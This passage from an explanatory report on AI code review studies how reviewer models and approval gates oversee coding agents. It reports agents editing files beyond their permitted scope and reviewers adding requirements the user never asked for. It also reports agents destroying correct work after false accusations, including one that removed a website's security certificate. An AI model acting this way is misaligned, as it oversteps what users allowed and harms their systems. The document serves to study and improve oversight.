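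**A separate reviewer of the action** examines each proposed step before it runs and doesn't have to share the agent's reasoning. *CreepScope* mentions two such systems. Task Shield checks whether a proposed tool call advances the user's task, and ToolSafe judges whether the call is safe, given the request and the earlier steps. A reviewer that made only these two checks would approve the edit to `checkout.py`, because it advances the task and endangers nothing, so the reviewer also has to check whether the user permitted the edit.

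There is little evidence of how accurately a reviewer can tell whether an agent exceeded its authority. Qu and colleagues ran their agents without approval gates, so their rates of overeager actions don't show how many a gate would stop. In the study by Do and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash read finished logs and agreed with people 92.5% of the time about whether the agent had changed the system unnecessarily. But when violations are rare, a reviewer that never reports one will also agree with people most of the time. Do and colleagues found that several judge models had almost no agreement beyond chance on some measures, and attributed this largely to labels that fell mostly into one category.

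For the checkout, the methods work best together. A rule blocks edits outside `pricing.py`, a reviewer looks for attempts to get round the rule from inside that file, and the agent asks the user about the blocked edit: "`checkout.py` also rejects 100%, so customers still can't use the discount. May I change that check too?" If the user agrees, the harness should add the user's exact words to the statement of authority. This permission covers only that check, not the rest of `checkout.py` or later tasks.

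Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. One paper in Rashidi's survey examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that agent programs often offer only unrestricted file access or constant requests for approval. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to ask when the scope changes substantially, when it can't proceed or before it does anything destructive. The user has already said that only `pricing.py` should change, so the agent should ask before editing `checkout.py`, even if a one-line edit seems like a reversible assumption. It can finish and test the edit to `pricing.py` while it waits for an answer.

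## How often does a strict reviewer reject correct code?

Mohsin and colleagues tell an agent in their audit prompt to assume its patch is wrong. Such an instruction may catch more wrong patches, but it can also lead a model to report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen call this over-correction, and they measured how often it happens and how much it depends on what the model is asked to do.

### More demanding prompts, more false rejections

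The test set has more than 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each task has a written requirement, a correct function and a buggy one. Five models judged both functions using three prompts, without running any code. The short prompt asks only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code meets the requirement. The second also asks for a reason. The demanding prompt asks for a verdict and, if it is no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives results for three of the models on HumanEval's 164 tasks.

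| Model | Prompt | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Short | 26.2% | 2.44% |
| | With a reason | 58.5% | 0% |
| | Demanding | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Short | 26.2% | 2.44% |
| | With a reason | 34.1% | 1.21% |
| | Demanding | 36.0% | 0.61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Short | 25.6% | 8.54% |
| | With a reason | 23.2% | 7.32% |
| | Demanding | 34.1% | 5.49% |

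With the demanding prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 of the 164 correct functions, up from 43, and accepted none of the buggy ones, down from 4. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so writing the explanation can't have caused GPT-4o's rejections. Asking for an explanation or a repair seems to shift the verdict, perhaps because it implies that the code has a fault. In 93% of the 61 cases where GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, GPT-4o had rejected code that its explanation supported.

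The effect is less certain for Claude and Gemini. In a later experiment with the same demanding prompt, Jin and Chen report initial false rejection rates of 46.0% for Claude and 25.0% for Gemini, compared with 36.0% and 34.1% earlier, and do not explain the difference. These two models' rates therefore varied about as much between experiments with the same prompt as they did between prompts. GPT-4o's rate changed much less and was 70.7% in the later experiment.

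All three models are now old, and the tasks are short, self-contained functions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would reject a correct patch in a large project.

### What the false rejections claimed

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main reason. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them, and complaints about style or speed were rare. The examples in the table are invented and use the discount function after an agent has corrected its condition to `0 <= percent <= 100`.

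| Reason | Share | Example of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The range check does not work properly" |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function must round the percentage" |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "The function rejects 100" |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The issue allows only percentages above 0" |

The claimed logic errors often came without a counterexample, so they were unsupported and there was nothing specific to check. A claimed boundary error is easier to dismiss, because a single call with the boundary value, such as 100, shows whether the function accepts it.

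Running the code can't disprove a finding that rests on a requirement the reviewer added. The function doesn't round the percentage, so any test for rounding will fail. The finding is still wrong, because the issue doesn't require rounding and a reviewer's idea of good practice isn't an accepted basis for a finding. Comparing the finding with the exact wording of the issue exposes both added requirements and misread specifications.

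Jin and Chen recommend that a reviewer cite the clause the code violates, give an input that produces a wrong result, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. They did not test this advice, but it would at least make most of these false findings easier to recognise.

### Newer reviewers make the opposite error

A more recent experiment found few false rejections and many false acceptances. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django issues in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers could read the repository, run commands and write their own tests. Under the prompt's rules, they could fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and had to put remarks about style or performance in separate feedback.

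All 90 patches pass the benchmark's own tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a later check of every label. They also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Correct patches rejected, low → high effort | Wrong patches accepted, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% → 6% | 67% → 45% |
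| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6% → 9% | 65% → 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% → 11% | 78% → 51% |

The highest false rejection rate was 20%, for Haiku at medium effort. Several differences from Jin and Chen's experiment could explain the reversal. The models were newer, they could run code, and the prompt limited the grounds for rejection. The wrong patches had already passed one set of tests, so their faults were probably harder to find than the bugs in Jin and Chen's short functions.

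With a more demanding prompt, GPT-4o accepted slightly less of the buggy code but rejected far more of the correct code. Opus accepted 12 fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, while the number of correct patches it rejected stayed at two.

Across all the models and effort settings, 27 reviews rejected a correct patch. Language models classified the claims in those reviews, and no person checked the classifications. Only one review described a defect that doesn't occur. In 18 cases, the defect was real but the developers' own fix has it too, and 15 of the 27 reviews demanded more than the issue required. Reviewers that could run the code rarely reported a nonexistent defect, but they still added requirements.

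The false acceptance rates may be overestimates. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model judged that the issue does not require the behaviour the failing test checks. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect in its feedback but accepted the patch anyway. Some of these acceptances may have been right, because the issue didn't ask for the missing behaviour.

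The false rejection rates are also uncertain. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the verdicts, and under the original labels Opus rejected 10% to 17% of the correct patches. The sample is small and comes from one project, but it shows that a reviewer with tools can reject correct code less often than GPT-4o did.

### How far can a developer trust a rejection?

The answer depends on both the reviewer's error rates and how many of the patches are correct. Suppose GPT-4o reviews 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and makes errors at the rates it showed on HumanEval.

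| | Short prompt | Demanding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches rejected (of 60) | 16 | 44 |
| Wrong patches rejected (of 40) | 39 | 40 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 71% | 48% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 1 | 0 |

With the demanding prompt, slightly more than half of the patches the reviewer rejects are correct. Its approvals are very reliable, but it approves only 16 patches.

At the rates for Opus 5.5 with medium effort, the same team's reviewer would reject about 3 correct patches and 21 wrong ones. Most rejections would be right, but 19 wrong patches would pass. Opus reviewed harder cases, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

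The demanding GPT-4o prompt prevents one false acceptance but causes 28 more false rejections, so it is worth using only if a false acceptance is at least 28 times as bad as a false rejection. That may be true for software in a medical device, but it is unlikely to be true for a change to a button's colour.

The break-even ratio falls to about 2 if only 10 of the 100 patches are correct, and rises to about 170 if 90 are. These ratios are rough because the drop in false acceptances on HumanEval comes from only four buggy functions.

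If a reviewer estimates the probability that a patch is wrong, a program can take the costs into account directly. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. The expected cost is lowest if the program rejects a patch when

probability that the patch is wrong ≥ *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

If wrongly accepting a patch is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold for rejection is a 50% chance that the patch is wrong. If wrongly accepting one is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A patch with a 20% chance of being wrong passes at the 50% threshold and fails at the 9% threshold. The 20% estimate should stay the same, because the patch hasn't changed.

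Telling a model how bad each kind of error is can change its estimate of how likely a patch is to fail. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, on 720 patches, half of which had failed their tests. One prompt treated false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, and the other treated a false acceptance as ten times as bad. Between the two prompts, the reviewers' estimates for the same patch and evidence differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the difference was clearly larger than between repeated runs of the same prompt. Three reviewers gave lower probabilities of failure on average when the prompt treated false acceptances as worse, which made them more lenient when they needed to be stricter.

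When accepting a wrong patch was penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a correct one, all four reviewers did worse than a rule that rejects everything. For each pair of one correct and one wrong patch, that rule's penalty is 1, while the reviewers' penalties were between 1.4 and 3.7. When Kudum and colleagues instead applied the threshold in code to the estimates from the equal-penalty prompt, the penalty fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. However, this method accepted at most 2.25% of the patches, so it was nearly the same as rejecting them all.

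These reviewers couldn't run code, so the result may not hold for reviewers that can. But telling a reviewer that mistakes have serious consequences probably won't make it stricter. It is safer to ask for the probability without mentioning consequences and let a program apply the threshold.

### Testing the reviewer's own fix

In their demanding prompt, Jin and Chen ask the reviewer for corrected code, which makes it possible to test a rejection. When the reviewer rejects the code and supplies a fix, their Fix-guided Verification Filter tests both versions with the benchmark's own tests and extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

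| Original code | Proposed fix | What this suggests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | The fix breaks correct code | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repairs a real fault | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask again, up to twice |

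Suppose a reviewer rejects the correct condition `0 <= percent <= 100` and proposes `0 < percent <= 100`. A test that applies a 0% discount passes on the original and fails on the proposed fix, so the filter accepts the original. Unlike the differential check, the filter compares the code with the reviewer's proposed fix.

The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark. Some of the changes must come from differences between runs. For example, Gemini's false acceptance rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, which the filter can't have caused because it can only overturn rejections.

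For GPT-4o, the filter did little more than undo the effect of the demanding prompt. With the filter, GPT-4o rejected 23.2% of the correct HumanEval functions and accepted 1.8% of the buggy ones, nearly the same result as the short prompt achieved without running any tests. The filter helped Claude more, lowering its false rejection rate to 8.7%, compared with 26.2% for the short prompt.

The bigger problem is that the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. Someone who has those tests can run them on the code directly and has much less need for a reviewer. An agent working on a new issue lacks such tests, and Jin and Chen do not report how well the filter works with only the extra tests. Weak tests also let buggy code through, since the original code and an equally faulty fix can both pass. Jin and Chen give this as a reason for the added false acceptances on QuixBugs, where the tests are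 often shallow.

Without a trusted set of tests, an agent can still treat the proposed fix like a surviving mutant in mutation testing and look for an input on which the fix and the original code behave differently. If it finds one, it can use the issue to decide which behaviour is correct. If it finds none, the reviewer's finding remains unsupported.

Other remedies rely on a model's judgement, such as having a critic audit the reviewer or prompting the reviewer to reconsider. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these with GPT-5.6 as the reviewer. A prompt modelled on Jin and Chen's filter reduced false findings from 2.14 to 1.92 per submitted change, but the share of valid findings it kept also fell, from 58% to 54%. Asking the reviewer to reflect on its findings raised false findings to 2.39 per change.

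### What happens when an agent acts on a false finding?

An agent may change correct code to satisfy a false finding that a developer could ignore. Song and colleagues gave a coding agent 121 issues to resolve. It resolved 61% with no review to guide it, 93% with accurate reviews and 53% with false ones. The drop with false reviews is about ten issues, and the paper gives no margin of error. Accurate reviews helped four times as much as false ones hurt, but when a patch is already correct, there is no fault for a review to help fix.

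Even when a reviewer is right to reject code, its explanation might lead an agent to edit code unrelated to the fault. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval functions, its explanations described the right symptom in 98.2% of cases but the right type of bug in only 59.1%.

Many changes made after a review don't cause tests to fail. In an exploratory experiment by Zhai and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, 405 patches passed the tests both before and after review, and the review had changed 86 of them. Any unnecessary changes among those 86 patches still give a developer more to read and may take the patch outside its edit scope.

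The damage can be much worse when the agent can't check the accusation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models in Claude Code on 365 tasks. In each scored run, the agent's work was correct before a message or a project file falsely blamed it for a later problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were on systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

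The agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% with Claude Opus 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest rate in the study. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Models rate their own work leniently, but evidently they still give in when someone else says the work is wrong.

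The accusations came from colleagues and project files rather than code reviewers, and the researchers made them impossible to check. A coding agent can test many review findings by running the code, so acting on a false finding may do less damage.

Mao and colleagues also tried a written rule requiring new, independently checkable evidence before the agent undoes or deletes verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 combined, across four agent programs, the rule cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. With a gate in the harness that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them, the share was 11.9%. All the accusations in the experiment were false, so the results don't show whether the rule would also make agents resist true accusations.

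An agent can apply the same rule to review findings about its discount patch. If the reviewer says the function rejects 100, the agent calls it with 100 and drops the finding if the call raises no error. If the reviewer shows that a call with 0 raises an error, the agent has a counterexample to a stated requirement and should fix the code. If the reviewer wants the percentage rounded, the agent should leave the code unchanged and mention the suggestion to the user, who can decide whether to make it a requirement.

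## What does a second model or an opposing reviewer add?

A developer who wants a better reviewer than the agent itself can change the reviewer's model, its role or the information it receives. For the original discount patch, which accepts 100 but wrongly rejects 0, the developer could send the diff to another company's model, tell the reviewer to argue against the patch, or withhold the agent's closing summary. People often make all three changes at once. If the new reviewer then notices that the function rejects 0, nobody can tell which change helped. That matters because withholding the summary uses no extra tokens, while a pair of arguing reviewers can multiply the number of tokens an agent uses.

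### Changing only the model

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* came close to isolating the effect of changing the reviewing model. It reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the artifacts, reviewed them in a fresh session, and models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them too. All the reviewers got the same prompt and saw only the artifact. The table gives each reviewer's F1 score.

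| Reviewer | All artifacts | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

Neither of the other models differed significantly from Claude overall. Claude scored highest on code, where it had written the functions, but both other models did much better on tutorials. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming patterns, though each category has only ten artifacts and Song did not test these differences for significance.

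One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%). The 14-point gain is statistically significant, but much of it may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A team with access to the better reviewer may therefore gain little by adding a second model.

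A different model also raises different false alarms. By Song's keyword count, 187 of the 1,995 false findings from the other models reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

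The researchers also used one model's answers to grade another's. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer. A code reviewer that misreads an issue the same way the author did could pass a faulty patch for the same reason.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that one judge's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases.

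The correlation between the strong models' errors hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how often weaker models failed, so hard cases that fool everyone probably don't explain much of it. A reviewer whose errors are independent can still be a poor reviewer if it makes too many of them. Strong and weak models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), yet adding weak judges did not help much. A panel of six strong and five weak models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies.

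Choosing models that behave differently may help more than choosing models with different makers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed texts from 38 models together to measure how much their patterns overlapped. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks, correcting for options that attract most models. The pairs with the most similar texts had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The pairs with the most different texts averaged 0.086, which is about half as high but still above chance.

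Shared errors also limit how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provides about as much independent information as two judges.

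None of these experiments tested code review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the nearest evidence, a 2025 study of code generation and repair by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen. When several models voted on candidate solutions, they converged on the same ones, which looked plausible but did the wrong thing.

### What correlation does to a second review

A small calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of wrong patches, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then

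share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

extra share caught by the second reviewer = *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *ρ*)

If each reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong patches, the miss rate *m* is 0.4. An independent second reviewer would catch another 24. If the two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.56, the second would catch only about 11 more, and at a correlation of 1 it would catch none.

The developer also has to decide what to do when the reviewers disagree. The next table assumes that each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 of 100 correct patches, with the same correlation between their false rejections.

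| Reject a patch if | Wrong patches caught (independent) | Correct patches rejected (independent) | Wrong patches caught (correlation 0.56) | Correct patches rejected (correlation 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer rejects it | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Either of two reviewers rejects it | 84 | 19 | 71 | 14 |
| Both reviewers reject it | 36 | 1 | 49 | 6 |

When two reviewers' errors are correlated, their combined result is closer to that of a single reviewer. The second review then adds less, whether the team acts on a flag from either reviewer to catch more faults or requires both to flag a change to reduce false alarms.

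The value of 0.56 comes from judging responses, so it is only an illustration for code. Song's mixed pair gives an example from actual reviews, in which Claude matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. If they had found errors independently, GPT-5.4 would have added about 40 to Claude's 56, but it added 29, just over a quarter fewer. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31.

### Giving the reviewer an opponent

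A developer can also keep the model and change its role. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role in a procedure they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, so its results cannot come from a second model. The procedure works as follows:

1. The main agent writes a plan or a piece of code.
2. A reviewer with its own conversation lists the faults it sees.
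3. A critic checks whether those faults are real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. The reviewer answers the critic, and they continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds. Nobody edits the work during this exchange.
5. The main agent revises the work, and a new review begins. The process ends early only if the reviewer finds no fault at first and the critic immediately agrees.

Qiu and Gill compared this with simpler methods on 105 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard. One of the methods, MARS, uses three reviewer agents that do not see one another's comments and a fourth that combines their reviews.

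| Method | Agents | All tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 63% |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 68% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 75% |

Adversarial Review passed about ten more tasks than no review and five more than MARS, though the paper's text also gives MARS a score of 85%, which would put it nearly level with Adversarial Review. The result doesn't show that the argument itself caused the gain, because Adversarial Review let the main agent revise its code repeatedly, while the setups with one or two ordinary reviewers let it edit only once.

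Adversarial Review did worse at reviewing code than at writing it. On 100 real code changes from SWE-PRBench, Qiu and Gill scored four methods by how well their comments matched those of human reviewers. Adversarial Review had the lowest F1, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case, the critic raised a real concern, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. Someone who saw only the final agreement would think two reviewers had independently cleared the code.

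To fix this, Qiu and Gill required the critic to agree with a finding, disagree and cite code that contradicts it, or raise a concern without such evidence. If the critic raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that either confirms the fault or refutes it. This raised F1 to 0.533, the best score of the four methods. However, Qiu and Gill found the problem and tested the fix on the same 100 changes, so the score may overstate how well the new prompt works. The scoring also penalizes a method for correct comments that the human reviewer didn't make.

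On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code resolved 71.6% of the 500 issues with no review, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with the original, unconstrained version of Adversarial Review. That version resolved 18 more issues than no review but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Unlike the other methods, Adversarial Review also made the agent write a plan and submit it for review before coding, so some of the gain may come from planning. The study did not compare Adversarial Review with spending the same number of tokens on fresh attempts, the approach that beat auditing in the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues.

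### How disagreement can widen a patch

Two cases from the SWE-bench runs show how the critic can help or harm. In the first, the plotting library Matplotlib lost its settings for hidden axis labels when a user cleared a plot. Without a critic, the agent restored the settings after the library had erased them, and the patch failed the hidden tests. With Adversarial Review, the reviewer made a similar mistake, but the critic flagged it. The agent then changed the code that erased the settings, and its patch of about 20 lines passed.

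In the other case, the issue was a request for a new option for writing tables in a certain format with the astronomy library Astropy. Without review, the agent added the option in 24 lines, and its patch passed the tests. During Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the function that reads tables. The critic did not object that reading tables was outside the issue. The agent then added a reading method and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed. Qiu and Gill consider both extra changes unnecessary, but they do not say which one made the tests fail.

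The prompts help explain this kind of scope creep. The critic has to say whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any, but not whether fixing the fault is part of the task. For the discount patch, a reviewer might point out that the function fails if someone enters the percentage as text. The critic can confirm this, and the agent then adds a conversion that wasn't requested in the issue. The MARS prompt, by contrast, includes an instruction for reviewers to check for unrelated additions.

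The stopping rule forces the agent to revise the work if the reviewer and critic disagree at any point, even if they end up agreeing that it has no faults. A safer rule would let the agent stop when the final review is clean. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope, but they did not test one.

### Refuting reported defects in stages

An opposing reviewer can also protect correct code from false findings. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Some agents reported possible defects, and others tried to refute the reports before anyone sent them to the developers.

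The final version of the procedure changes role, information and model at different stages:

- **Stage A.** One agent argues that the defect is real. Two others try to refute it and see only the claim, without the first agent's reasoning.
- **Stage B.** Two agents argue for the defect and three argue against it. Some get a full summary of the case and others only the claim, so they don't all start from the same account.
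- **Stage C.** An agent tries to reproduce the defect by running the code. Others check whether the report exaggerates its severity.
- **Stage D.** A model from another family examines the claim with minimal background.

The procedure eliminated about 135 of some 171 candidates (79%). In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure, it eliminated 25 of 30 (83%). Agarwal worked out the larger total afterwards by assigning earlier decisions to the final stages, and the numbers are rough. The rates given for stages A and B imply about 134 eliminations, and Agarwal credits stage D with about five more, which adds up to about 139 rather than 135.

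A high elimination rate does not show that the procedure judges defects well. If five of the 30 candidates were real defects and exactly those five survived, the procedure would have made no errors. If ten were real and five of them survived, it would have lost half the real defects. The elimination rate is 83% in both cases, and discarding 25 candidates at random would give the same rate. Agarwal did not measure recall, so the number of real defects lost is unknown.

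At least one real defect would have been missed if nobody had re-examined the agents' decision to dismiss it. The defect was in the colour-management library lcms2, and the agents unanimously dismissed the report because triggering the defect seemed to require a 174 MB file. Another agent, instructed to look for ways to make the attack work, found a 4.8 KB trigger. A person overruled the dismissal, and the defect became a publicly registered vulnerability.

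Limited evidence suggests that adding a second model helps. In work on the file-system library libfuse, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved, and found three bugs that those agents had missed. But one person ran the whole campaign and kept changing the procedure, and no experiment removed one stage at a time, so the results can't separate the effects of the second model, the opposing roles and the restricted information.

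Agarwal also tried a simpler version on SWE-bench Verified and fixed five SymPy issues that no publicly logged submission had resolved, but checked the patches against the benchmark's own tests.

### When reviewers agree and the code disagrees

Reviewers' arguments failed to expose the worst mistake in Agarwal's campaign. More than 80 agents examined OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a supposed flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the program responds to altered ones. They had all assumed that an altered message with valid formatting would yield the real key. It actually yields a wrong key, which fails a later check in the same way as a badly formatted message, so the attacker learns nothing. A fresh agent compiled the library, ran three test cases, and found no difference in behaviour. Agarwal then made running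 the code a required stage.

Running the code can expose real faults as well as false ones. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes building an AI agent that trades shares in a practice account. An independent reviewer was told to run attacks on each change before it was merged, and caught 13 defects. In one, approving an outdated proposal would have silently undone a newer limit on losses. Zhang and Li report that several of the defects could be found only by making the failure happen.

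This is one team's account of its own system, and it has no comparison group that only read the code. An attack tests only the failures that someone thinks to try, and the review missed problems that appeared in use. For several days, four trading strategies had no active protection against losses, although every page displayed them as normal. The operator found this manually.

### Do developers accept the findings?

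Outside experiments, a project's maintainers decide whether a finding deserves action. Agarwal notes that curl, a tool for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Agarwal's own campaign led to four registered vulnerabilities and eight other security-related fixes that maintainers merged. Those decisions are better evidence than agreement among agents, but Agarwal chose the targets and compiled the results, and the list of successes doesn't give the share of reports that maintainers accepted.

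Adoption figures for AI reviewers need similar care. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a 90.9% relative increase in developers' adoption of review suggestions over a baseline AI reviewer. That could be a rise from 11% to 21% or from 44% to 84%. Developers may also adopt a harmless suggestion that fixes nothing, or reject a correct one because they lack time. A company reporting adoption of its own reviewer also chooses which projects to include and what counts as adoption. Adoption rates also exclude the faults the reviewer missed, and the only way to count those is to examine the changes it passed.

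## How does self-review compare with independent checking by people?

Organisations that depend on accuracy have long had people check each other's work, and some have measured the results. Their figures aren't comparable with those for language models because the tasks and errors differ, but they help explain which conditions make a human check effective. A model reviewing its own change can reproduce only some of those conditions.

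### Inspections by colleagues

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a procedure that IBM used to find errors before testing. About four people meet to go through a design or a program: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. One participant, usually the coder, explains the material in their own words while the group looks for errors. The group records each error but does not discuss how to fix it. The author then fixes the errors, and the moderator checks that every problem has been resolved. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

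Two programmers at the insurer Aetna used inspections while writing a business program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more. Fagan calculates an "error detection efficiency" of 82%, which corresponds to recall.

This figure includes only errors that somebody eventually found, because nobody can count all the errors in a program. Counting any that stayed hidden for the six months would lower it. On a systems-programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

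Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are review meetings run by the work's author. In later testing, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in walk-throughs. Having an outside moderator can't explain the whole difference, because inspections also included moderator training, checklists of common errors and a follow-up of every fix.

The meeting may matter less than Fagan thought. He reported that people found far fewer errors while preparing alone than during the meeting. But Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, lists later findings that reviewers detect most defects during preparation and that the meeting mainly consolidates them. If so, separate readers provide most of the benefit, and several fresh model sessions could imitate them cheaply. The imitation would be imperfect because copies of one model differ only in their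 instructions, unlike a tester and a designer, whose different work leads them to notice different things.

A coding agent could adopt much of the rest of the procedure, such as listing all the faults before fixing any, using a checklist, and repeating the whole review after a large revision. Fagan also valued inspections because programmers learned within days which mistakes they tended to make. A model doesn't learn this way unless someone saves the findings and loads them into later sessions.

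People also have reputations to protect. Fagan insisted that managers must never use inspection results to appraise programmers. A model has no career at stake, but the experiments on self-attribution bias showed that it can still be lenient about its own work.

### Authors reviewing their own code

Watts Humphrey, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Personal Software Process (PSP), a method for individual programmers. Programmers record their defects and the time spent removing them, and review their own designs and code before testing.

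In lecture slides on Humphrey's textbook, Turk (1997) reports that fixing a defect took 8 to 12 times as long in unit testing as in code review, and 16 to 60 times as long after unit testing. Reviews also found three to five times as many defects per hour as testing did. One reason is that a reviewer sees the defect itself, whereas a failed test shows only a symptom whose cause the programmer still has to find.

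Programmers who review their own code miss a substantial share of its defects. *Quality Is Free*, an analysis of data from PSP courses, found that nearly a quarter of all the defects programmers detected were still present when unit testing began. Review didn't find all of the other three-quarters, because PSP programmers normally compile their code between code review and unit testing, and the compiler catches some mistakes. Fagan's code inspections took place after the program had compiled cleanly, so comparing his 82% with the PSP figure can't show whether colleagues find more defects than authors do.

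Prechelt, Unger and Gramberg (1997) also taught the method at the University of Karlsruhe and reported a measurable benefit, but they found it hard to keep students motivated.

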